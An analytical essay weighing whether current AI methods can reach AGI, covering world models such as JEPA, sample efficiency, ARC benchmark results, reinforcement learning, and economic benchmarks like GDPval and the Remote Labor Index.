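Both studies support LeCun's view that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good model of the world. Astronomers, for example, predicted the planets' positions quite well for centuries while believing that everything circled the Earth. The studies don't show that a JEPA would do better, because it is also trained to predict.

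*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) tried to test the two approaches against each other in FLUX, a game whose rules are written in ordinary language. Language models that read the rules and played from text won about 11% of the time. Other agents won about 79%, but they had an exact simulator of the game and had practised in it through reinforcement learning. The contest therefore shows the value of a simulator and practice more than a defect in language models. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own simulators when ARC Prize let it use code. Alaswad and colleagues also concede that a world model trained only by watching can mistake correlation for cause, and that it needs data on what happens when somebody intervenes.

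### A continuous path from text to states

Dubois argues that the choice between language models and world models is a false one. In his account, a language model is a restricted world model. Its state is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and the next state is the old text with that token on the end. He then describes a series of small changes that lead towards JEPA:

- Predict several tokens at once, which improved results on code and needs only a few extra outputs.
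- Predict a compressed summary of the text still to come.
- Predict the network's own next internal state, which can still use ordinary text as training data.
- Predict the state of an outside world after an action, as a JEPA does.

The formal claim is correct but proves little, because Dubois's definition treats the text itself as the "world". Predicting the result of adding a token to the text is trivial, and all the difficulty is in choosing the token. The series of changes is more useful because it shows that developers can move away from pure token prediction without starting again.

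Dubois admits that the last change is much larger than the others. There are about 10¹³ tokens of text, but he estimates that there are only about 10⁹ samples of recorded actions and their results. The drop may be less severe than these figures imply, since V-JEPA 2 learned most of what it needed from video without actions and then used under 62 hours of robot data.

### Generative world models in 2026

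Several companies have nevertheless bet on video generation as a way to predict the physical world. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a single transformer that handles text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. The company says the model performs better with more training computation and expects this to continue.

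Odyssey, a Californian company, released a model in 2026 that generates interactive scenes in real time. According to Inc. Russia, Odyssey-3 Pro scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, which tests whether generated video obeys the physics of fluids, solids, light, magnetism and heat. It reached that score by choosing one of eight videos for each problem, and averaged 63.37 without that selection.

Odyssey's claims about control matter more than the realism of its videos, because a realistic video doesn't prove that a model can guide action. The company says that a system built on Odyssey-3 operated several robot arms after training on a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and recovered from failed grasps even though the demonstrations contained none. V-JEPA 2 used a similarly small amount of robot data. Odyssey also says that a controller trained on about two hours of the video game Grand Theft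 Auto V worked in Red Dead Redemption 2 without more training. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't include success rates like those Meta published.

Runway, which also makes video generators, released a robot model called Praxis-1 in September 2026. Its co-chief executive, Germanidis, explains in the sponsored essay *Runway* that the company trains on video first because robot data is scarce and video is practically unlimited. Customers can then adapt the model to their own robots. Meta followed the same plan with V-JEPA 2, except that its model predicts embeddings and Runway's predicts pixels.

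Some newer systems combine the two approaches. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the video lets researchers check the model's predictions against what really happens. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one network both to predict embeddings, as a JEPA does, and to generate actions. The network can act on its first proposal or use its predictions to compare several. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes another method, JEPA-VLA, that feeds embeddings from a frozen JEPA into an existing vision-language-action model.

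### Objective, data or network

The network architecture is the least likely source of the gap. V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA, Atlas and the π models all use transformers. Dubois suspects that continuous data will need a new kind of network, because current models cut images into patches and treat each patch much like a word. But RoboJEPA processes images this way, and it kept gaining skills as it grew.

JEPA differs from generative models mainly in its objective, and among the four grades of change it counts as a replacement of generative prediction. The best evidence for it is its advantage over Cosmos in speed and success, but that comparison wasn't controlled. Cosmos was built to make videos, and Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with it. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same data with the same amount of computation, then give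 them the same time to plan.

Training data explains these results at least as much as architecture does. Recorded actions are scarce, and the π models failed at a task whose name rarely appeared in their training data. The taxi models learned a better map when trained on varied journeys. RoboJEPA's error was also close to the lowest possible with its data and training.

Generative models have had some success at controlling robots that handle objects, a task they should fail if LeCun is right that such models can't lead to AGI. π0.5, which has a generative model at its core, picked up and placed objects 53% of the time in Meta's own tests, although Cosmos almost always failed at handling objects in 2025. Predicting embeddings has so far greatly reduced the computation needed for planning and made some skills more reliable, which is valuable for robots but falls short of an architectural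 breakthrough.

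## Learning from few examples and solving unfamiliar problems

People learn language from far fewer words than a language model needs. Suppose a person hears and reads 20,000 words a day. By the age of 18, the total is

18 × 365 × 20,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸

or about 130 million words. LeCun's figure of 3 × 10¹³ tokens for a large model's training text equals roughly 2.2 × 10¹³ words, at three quarters of a word per token. That is about 170,000 times as many. The daily figure is only an assumption, but someone who took in five times as much language would still be behind by a factor of 34,000.

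The model also learns more than any person knows, including dozens of languages and most academic subjects, so the gap in data per fact learned must be smaller than the gap in total data. But both sides of the dispute accept that models have much lower sample efficiency than people, meaning that they need more data to reach a given level of skill. The two sides disagree about whether this matters for AGI.

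### Two students of programming

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. The same model may do very well on hard programming tests.

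Sutskever explained the contrast by imagining two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train models on them all. They may also choose training material with the published tests in mind, which would raise scores without improving the models' other work.

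One objection is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that people may have a better method of learning than models do. This doesn't quite follow, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity.

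Sutskever says he has ideas about what the better method is but won't discuss them publicly. He did discuss one ingredient, a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He says current reinforcement learning often gives a model only one score, after thousands of steps. But he also said that anything a model can do with a value function can be done without one, only more slowly. If so, a value function would be an improvement in training rather than an architectural breakthrough.

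### Training environments and the evolution analogy

Developers now buy large numbers of training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. For example, an AI might practise building a financial model in a copy of Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this spending shows models can't yet learn on the job, as people do when they need unfamiliar software. Teaching models each program in advance would be pointless if they were going to gain this ability soon, and Patel argues that AGI isn't close if they won't.

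Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a standard problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and building a training pipeline for every small task is impractical. He also argues that existing robot hardware can already do useful work, since people learn to operate it by remote control with very little training, but that it lacks a system that can learn to control it.

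One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for using browsers and terminals but says that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. His argument is good evidence that developers don't expect today's models to pick up such skills reliably by themselves, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the architecture or the training.

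When Patel put the argument to Amodei in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other text, but generalisation improved when GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise more broadly too as it expands from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

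He called the difference in sample efficiency a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. A language model starts from random weights, while a baby's brain already has its regions connected to each other and to the senses. Pre-training therefore replaces part of evolution as well as part of the learning that people do in their lifetimes. On this view, it is unfair to compare the number of tokens a model trains on with the number of words a child hears, and we should compare how well each learns afterwards.

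Evolution, like pre-training, provides a starting point for learning, but the analogy is weaker for the knowledge that pre-training puts into a model. The human genome has about 3 billion letters with four possibilities each, so it can hold at most 0.75 GB, about half a percent of the size of Llama 3 70B's weights. Evolution can pass on a plan for the brain and rules for learning, but not the contents of a library. People learn facts and office software within their own lifetimes, so evolution doesn't explain why a model needs special training to use Excel. If evolution produced an unusually good way of learning, that supports Sutskever's view that models lack one.

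After training, models can pick up a short, self-contained rule from a few examples in the context window. They do much worse over a longer series of tasks. The best system in the Continual Learning Bench, described earlier, achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

### Chollet's definition and program search

In simplified form, Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is

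intelligence ≈ (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. A developer can't raise the result just by giving a system more practice, because experience is in the denominator. Prior knowledge is there too, so whatever people inherit from evolution counts against them in the same way.

His benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, is designed to keep both small. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that shapes fall to the bottom of the grid, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and has two attempts to get every cell right. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving them requires only knowledge that young children have, such as the idea of an object and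 simple counting.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains why Chollet expected ordinary deep learning to fail. A trained network relates a new situation to ones it has seen, so it has no basis for an answer when the rule is truly new. Chollet proposed treating each puzzle as a search for a program. The system combines simple operations, such as "rotate" or "fill with red", until it finds a combination that reproduces all the examples.

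This is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of steps. With n operations and d steps there are nᵈ programs, so 100 operations and five steps give ten billion. Chollet proposed letting a neural network suggest which operations to try. If it could narrow the choice to five at each step, only 3,125 programs would remain, and each could be run to check whether it is right.

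### From zero to 96%

The early results fitted the theory. In the first public competition, in 2020, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%, while a brute-force search program scored 20%. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024 when asked directly.

Ryan Greenblatt then had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, run them on the examples and debug the most promising. This raised the same model's score to 43%. The method was close to what Chollet had proposed, except that the model wrote whole programs instead of guiding the search step by step.

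In test-time training, the other big advance of 2024, the system makes extra examples from a puzzle's own demonstrations, trains a temporary copy of the model on them and then predicts the answer directly, without searching for programs. MindsAI, which pioneered the method, raised its score from 33% to 55.5% in a year. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted the answer directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. But the systems that used test-time training had also been trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, which a person doesn't need. One collection used in the competition contained 400,000.

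Reasoning models did better on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18%, and its successor o3 reached 87.5% a few months later, at $4,500 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96% by February 2026, at about $7 per puzzle. Models also reached high scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which requires more steps per puzzle, within a year of its release in March 2025.

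| Benchmark | System | Main method | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | Reasoning with many samples | 87.5% | $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Reasoning | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Extended reasoning | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | Test-time training | 24.0% | $0.20 |
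| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning | 31% | $0.81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Refinement loop | 54% | $31 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Extended reasoning | 84.6% | $13.62 |

(NVARC's score comes from a competition with strict limits on computing power and a separate set of hidden puzzles.)

In a refinement loop, a system proposes an answer, tests it against the examples, uses the errors to improve it and repeats. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, raising its score by 23 points at 38 times the cost. Within months, better models beat that result without the added loop and at much lower cost. Gemini 3 Deep Think's score rose from 45.1% at $77 per puzzle to 84.6% at under $14.

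Vahdati and colleagues are more pessimistic. Because every system scores lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, they infer a fundamental weakness in combining several steps. Their own figures make that hard to accept, because people's scores fell by more than Deep Think's. The average person solved 76% of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of ARC-AGI-2, a relative drop of 21%, compared with 12% for Deep Think. The "100%" usually given for humans means that at least one person solved each puzzle, or at least two for ARC-AGI-2. By early 2026, the best model scored well above the average person on both benchmarks.

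### What the puzzles showed about the theory

Chollet was right that enlarging models that answer immediately would not be enough. It's less clear that his proposed remedy, program search, was right. *ARC Prize 2025* interprets a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, which the model revises as it goes. On that reading, reasoning models do search for programs, as his theory requires. But a language model with reinforcement learning can do this search, so the theory no longer gives a reason to expect a new architecture. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, had already expressed a similar view in the GPT-4o period. According to Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, he thought a transformer could represent long chains of exact deduction, but that the right learning algorithm was missing.

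ARC Prize also suspects that the models' training had prepared them for the test. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so data about the benchmark must have been well represented in the model's training. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much this helped or whether it was deliberate. *ARC Prize 2025* claims more broadly that models reason well only where their training gave them enough relevant knowledge, and that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

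Failures on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026 seemed to confirm this. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted its moves on a paddle and ball that weren't there. But Astra's later scores on the benchmark's hidden games show that a newer model could often work out games it had not seen.

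The efficiency question is harder to settle with large models, because nobody outside the companies knows the training data. Several researchers have therefore trained very small networks on little besides the puzzles. CompressARC starts with random weights and learns from a single puzzle by looking for the most compact description of it. With 76,000 weights and about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card, it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. Gradient descent can evidently learn some rules from a handful of examples with no earlier training.

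The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and an unusual structure. It stores a draft answer and working notes as vectors. It updates the notes several times, uses them to correct the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which looked like evidence for a new architecture.

Ordinary transformers have since caught up. Vakde trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half and scored 44% and 7% (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% and 17% for a transformer with 75 million weights, trained in a little over four hours on one chip. Cognizant adapted its model to the puzzles, for instance by encoding each cell's position in two dimensions. Both sets of scores are self-reported and on public puzzles, but they suggest that recursion wasn't essential to the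 earlier score.

These networks can only solve ARC puzzles, so they don't show that a transformer could learn a language from 130 million words. Vakde argues that the benchmark remains unsolved as a test of data efficiency if we exclude large language models and systems that use large numbers of artificial puzzles. ARC Prize similarly thinks that high accuracy now depends mostly on engineering, while efficiency still needs new ideas. The target in the final ARC-AGI-2 competition is 85% within the contest's computing limits (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026), and the results are due on 4 December 2026 (ARC Prize, 2026).

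### The neurosymbolic position

Chollet's proposal is a form of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Its best-known advocate is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that neural networks alone can't reason reliably. A symbolic system can apply a rule such as "if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C" even if it has never encountered a similar case. A neural network has to learn this behaviour from examples and may learn it only approximately.

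Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of the case in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They think language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because people have already given those fields precise abstractions. For medicine or law, the researchers propose first building explicit abstractions, such as a knowledge graph, a network whose labelled links record facts. If one link records that drug A blocks enzyme B and another that enzyme B breaks down drug C, software can combine them into a question about taking A and C together and its correct answer. The researchers would then train a small language model on many such questions to make it a specialist in that field. An orchestrating model would send each part of a user's request to the right specialist.

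This plan would change the training data and the scaffold but could leave the transformer as it is. Belova and colleagues also don't aim for a single general system, because they think a society of specialists would make one redundant. The plan's weakness is that it needs the abstractions first. A system that can handle only fields with a finished knowledge graph won't cope with an unfamiliar problem.

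Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a solver that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combining it with NVARC's neural system gave 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, up from the 24% NVARC scored alone in 2025. The two methods evidently solve different puzzles, as Chollet and colleagues had also found for earlier systems. But large reasoning models had already scored more than twice as high, at a far higher price.

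A model that writes and runs code already combines neural and symbolic methods in an important sense, because the network proposes a program and the Python interpreter executes it exactly, using variables that can hold any value. Greenblatt's system worked this way in 2024. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. If the neurosymbolic claim is that AI needs symbolic machinery somewhere in the system, changing the software around the model is enough to meet that requirement.

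A stricter claim is that the network itself must represent symbols and rules. A code interpreter doesn't meet that requirement, and it can only run the programs the model produces. It also helps little with questions such as whether a witness is lying, because nobody knows how to express the relevant considerations as a program. But supporting the stricter claim would require evidence that networks fail at such questions because they lack internal symbols, and the ARC results don't provide it.

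### What reinforcement learning adds

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at what it could already do, pre-training sets a ceiling on its abilities. The difference is hard to see from ordinary scores. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Training that raises a model's first-attempt success rate to 90% is very useful, but the model could already have solved the same problems given enough attempts and a way to recognise the right answer. If the success rate starts at zero, a score given only at the end provides nothing to learn from.

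The ARC results show signs of such sharpening. GPT-4o rose from 5% to 43% through sampling and checking, with no change to its weights, so much of the ability was already in the model. Cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 390-fold between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which Vahdati and colleagues attribute mostly to fewer samples per puzzle. We'd expect this if training had made good answers more frequent, although o3 may also have used more samples than it needed.

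However, the distinction is less clear when training and search alternate. A system called SOAR has a language model search for programs, trains the model on the record of that search, and then searches again. It eventually solved 52% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. After each round, the model more often solves problems it used to solve rarely, and it can occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before. This process could in principle build new abilities from old ones, if the answers can be checked.

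Improving models through reinforcement learning may be expensive. Amodei says that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, which would mean that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. Patel cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. The two claims are compatible, since a million is six tenfold increases, and scores can rise steadily with each one even as the training becomes unaffordable.

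The need for checkable answers matters most for AGI because much important work doesn't have them. Amodei gave the examples of planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR and writing a novel. He told Patel that models already show substantial transfer from tasks that a program can check to ones it can't, but gave no measurements. He put the chance of reaching a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, and named tasks that can't be checked as his one fundamental uncertainty about it. Patel thought the emphasis on checking showed a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get better at both kinds of task.

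METR found that models designed no useful evaluations, even when they could finish a week's worth of checkable work. This suggests that the transfer from checkable tasks to other work is far from complete. There may still be some transfer, since the finding doesn't show how much the models had improved at designing evaluations. To measure the transfer, researchers would need to train a model only on checkable tasks and have experts judge its other work before and after.

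## How much economic value needs the missing capabilities

An employer who buys an AI system may not care whether it learns like a person, as long as the work gets done. Amodei made a version of this argument to Patel in February 2026. He said existing methods can generate trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning, and all the national security effects he worries about might also happen without it. He didn't claim that current systems were AGI, and he saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. Patel doubted that AI would change the world much without continual learning, because many employees become valuable only after several months in a job.

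The claim that a less general system could generate trillions of dollars is weaker than the claim that it could provide most of AGI's value. Patel put total wages at more than $50 trillion, and AI revenue of $2 trillion would be about 4% of that. But if AI companies charged a tenth of the wages their systems replaced, the same revenue would represent $20 trillion of work, or about 40%. We therefore can't determine from revenue alone how much of AGI's value a less general system provides.

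### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made a stronger claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that many specialised AI services could together do everything people expect from a general agent. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check those designs for faults. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to tasks nobody had planned for.

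For Patel's video editor, one service could collect his old episodes and his corrections, another could train an editing model on them, and a third could compare the model's cuts with a human editor's before releasing the model. The learning would happen in the process that produces each new version, not while the model is on the job. People learn and perform with the same brain, but Drexler points out that an AI industry can separate the two.

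Developers sell a few broad models and use scaffolds to adapt them to thousands of tasks, which is not quite what Drexler described. But as in his account, most of the learning still happens in the developer's training runs, not in the copy a customer uses.

Patel's example of a biologist who needed a classifier for her own laboratory's slides is a good test of this approach. In Drexler's model, building a training pipeline for her task is itself an automated service, so Patel's objection that this is impractical becomes an objection about cost. Collecting data, training a model and testing it could easily be worthwhile for a task that a million people share, but not for one that a single biologist needs for a week. A system that learned from a few examples would have a large advantage on the second kind of task, and we can't tell from Drexler's argument how much of the economy consists of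 such tasks.

### Whether slow adoption points to missing ability

If AI systems can already do so much, a common explanation for why companies haven't replaced more of their staff is diffusion, the time a new technology takes to spread through the economy. Patel told Amodei that this explanation is "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something.

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. A company can't be sure how good a new hire will be, and has to wait while they learn the job. An AI system could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes, share what it learned with its other copies, and be copied as often as needed once one copy had worked well. It should therefore be easier to bring into a company than a person. Companies still hire people and pay them tens of trillions of dollars, so he concludes that AI systems must lack something that people have.

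Amodei replied that diffusion takes time even when the product works. Any developer can set up Claude Code easily, but large companies adopt it many months later than individual programmers and start-ups. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their leaders have to justify the expense and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

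His comparison is useful because both groups of customers can buy the same model, so the model's general lack of ability can't explain why one group adopts it later. But large companies may have more unwritten rules and old systems that a newcomer has to learn. If so, a model's inability to learn on the job would slow adoption more at large companies than at start-ups.

The two explanations also overlap. Amodei mentioned old software that a company must rewrite before it can use the model. The model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to. A capable new employee would notice the problem and deal with it, so a model with that ability would spread faster. But companies have had generations to develop ways of hiring and supervising people, and are only starting to do the same for AI. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence for a missing ability, and even weaker evidence that the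 ability needs a new architecture.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Amodei said that progress also depends on Amdahl's law, a formula that computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If AI speeds up a share a of a job by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1/((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a report takes ten hours to write, and AI does eight hours' worth of that work ten times as fast. The report now takes 2.8 hours, with 0.8 for the AI's part and two for the rest, so the speed-up is about 3.6 times. Even if the AI's part took no time, the report would still take two hours, and the speed-up would be five times.

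The formula helps explain why AI can write most of a company's code without greatly increasing its output. Amodei distinguished between AI writing 90% of the lines of code and AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include testing features and setting up computer systems. He thought the first had already happened at Anthropic, but estimated that coding models had made the company only 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. AI would produce a 20% gain if it did one sixth of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged.

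Whether the last tasks hold most of the value depends on what the employer wants. In the example, automating 80% of the work saves 7.2 hours per report, and automating all of it with the same tenfold speedup would save 9. A company that needs one report a month therefore gets 80% of the possible saving without automating the last tasks.

The result is very different for a company that can sell as many reports as it produces. With partial automation, a worker who used to produce one report produces 3.6, a gain of 2.6. With full automation, they would produce 10, a gain of 9, so partial automation provides only 29% of the possible extra output. Research may be closer to this case, because there is no obvious limit to how many discoveries would be useful. Full automation also means that the number of people available no longer limits output.

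The tasks AI still can't do also matter more when work is worthless unless all of it is right. A builder can't use a floor plan with one wall in the wrong place, whereas a translator can sell nine good pages and redo the tenth. If a person must check everything, the time that takes limits how much work gets done, however good the AI becomes.

### GDPval and the cost of checking

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI models do office work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Workers in these occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a customer. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's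 without being told which is which.

In the original test, which used 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run newer models on GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its version of the test ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show how often Astra beats a professional.

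Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time an expert would save by using a model. On average, the expert needs H = 404 minutes to do a task alone and R = 109 minutes to check the model's attempt. If the model takes M minutes and its work is good enough with probability w, the expected time with one attempt is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

because the expert does the task from scratch whenever the attempt fails. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so T is about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone, although the model itself was 90 times as fast as the expert.

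| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o made the expert slower, because checking its work took more time than its occasional successes saved. With these checking times, a model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks before it saves any time. A model that succeeded on 74% of tasks would make the expert 1.85 times as fast with one attempt per task. If every attempt succeeded but the expert still checked them all, the expert would be about 3.6 times as fast.

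These estimates are probably too pessimistic in some ways. A real expert could correct a poor draft instead of starting again, and would get quicker at checking with practice. But the calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Graders considered about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.

GDPval barely measures the capabilities sceptics consider missing. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, and the benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on much unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. A model could therefore score 100% without remembering anything from one day to the next. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with prompts cut to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled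 to work out the context. That fits Patel's view of what models lack, but a person who had just joined the company would also struggle, and the experiment had no human comparison.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients, including architectural drawings, product animations, music and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average. The AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer.

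At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects made up only 1.2% of the total the freelancers had charged, so the work it could do was cheaper than average. Across all the agents, 46% of the deliverables were poor quality and 36% were incomplete. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Scale AI, which co-developed the benchmark, lists no score higher than Fable 5's on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard.

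The new models also had much better scaffolds than the models tested at launch had. They ran in Claude Code or Codex on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. The rise from 2.5% shows that the original result wasn't a fixed limit on what such systems can do, but because the scaffolds changed too, it doesn't measure how much the models alone improved.

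Many of the remaining failures come from working with images and software. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own visual work and fix its mistakes. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was badly malformed. An automated judge estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, partly because it also struggled to open 3D models in the right program and inspect them.

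Better perception and computer skills might therefore raise the score a great deal without any new ability to learn on the job. The projects don't require that ability, because they are self-contained and the benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to a client or belonging to a team. For the same reason, a perfect score wouldn't refute Patel.

Success on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, which fits the idea of a time horizon, but success on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models can easily do some projects that take a person hours, such as digital art, but still struggle to transcribe a short piece of music.

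Neither benchmark measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for work that a professional could finish in an hour, so a model can score low and still help a lot. Brand and Burnham think that even AI with very high scores on benchmarks like these would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. They also point out that the models work without the company policies and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind.

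Models score higher on a newer test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. It has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%. These tasks all have verifiable outcomes, so the result may not apply to work that depends on a client's taste.

### From more code to more useful software

Programming is the best place to look for economic effects, because the models are strong at it and programmers adopted them early. Patel cited a 2025 study of experienced developers working on code they already knew. They believed AI had made them faster, but they were about 20% less productive with it. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and that a company under so much commercial pressure would notice if its tools were slowing it down. He may be right about his own company, but the study is a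 good reason not to rely on how productive people feel.

Patel also saw little sign that faster coding was producing extra software. People told him they were starting many projects with Claude Code, but he couldn't see a "renaissance of software" with features that wouldn't otherwise exist. Amodei agreed that jobs are too complicated for the effects to be instant, but he still expected them to come very fast.

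According to the bottleneck formula, a large speedup in coding could have only a small effect on finished products. Suppose writing code takes up a third of the work of producing a program. If AI makes that part three times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes only about 29% faster. Demand can be a bottleneck too, because people have limited time to try new software, and an AI that learned perfectly on the job wouldn't give them more of it. The amount of code could therefore grow faster than its economic value even if the models weren't missing any capabilities.

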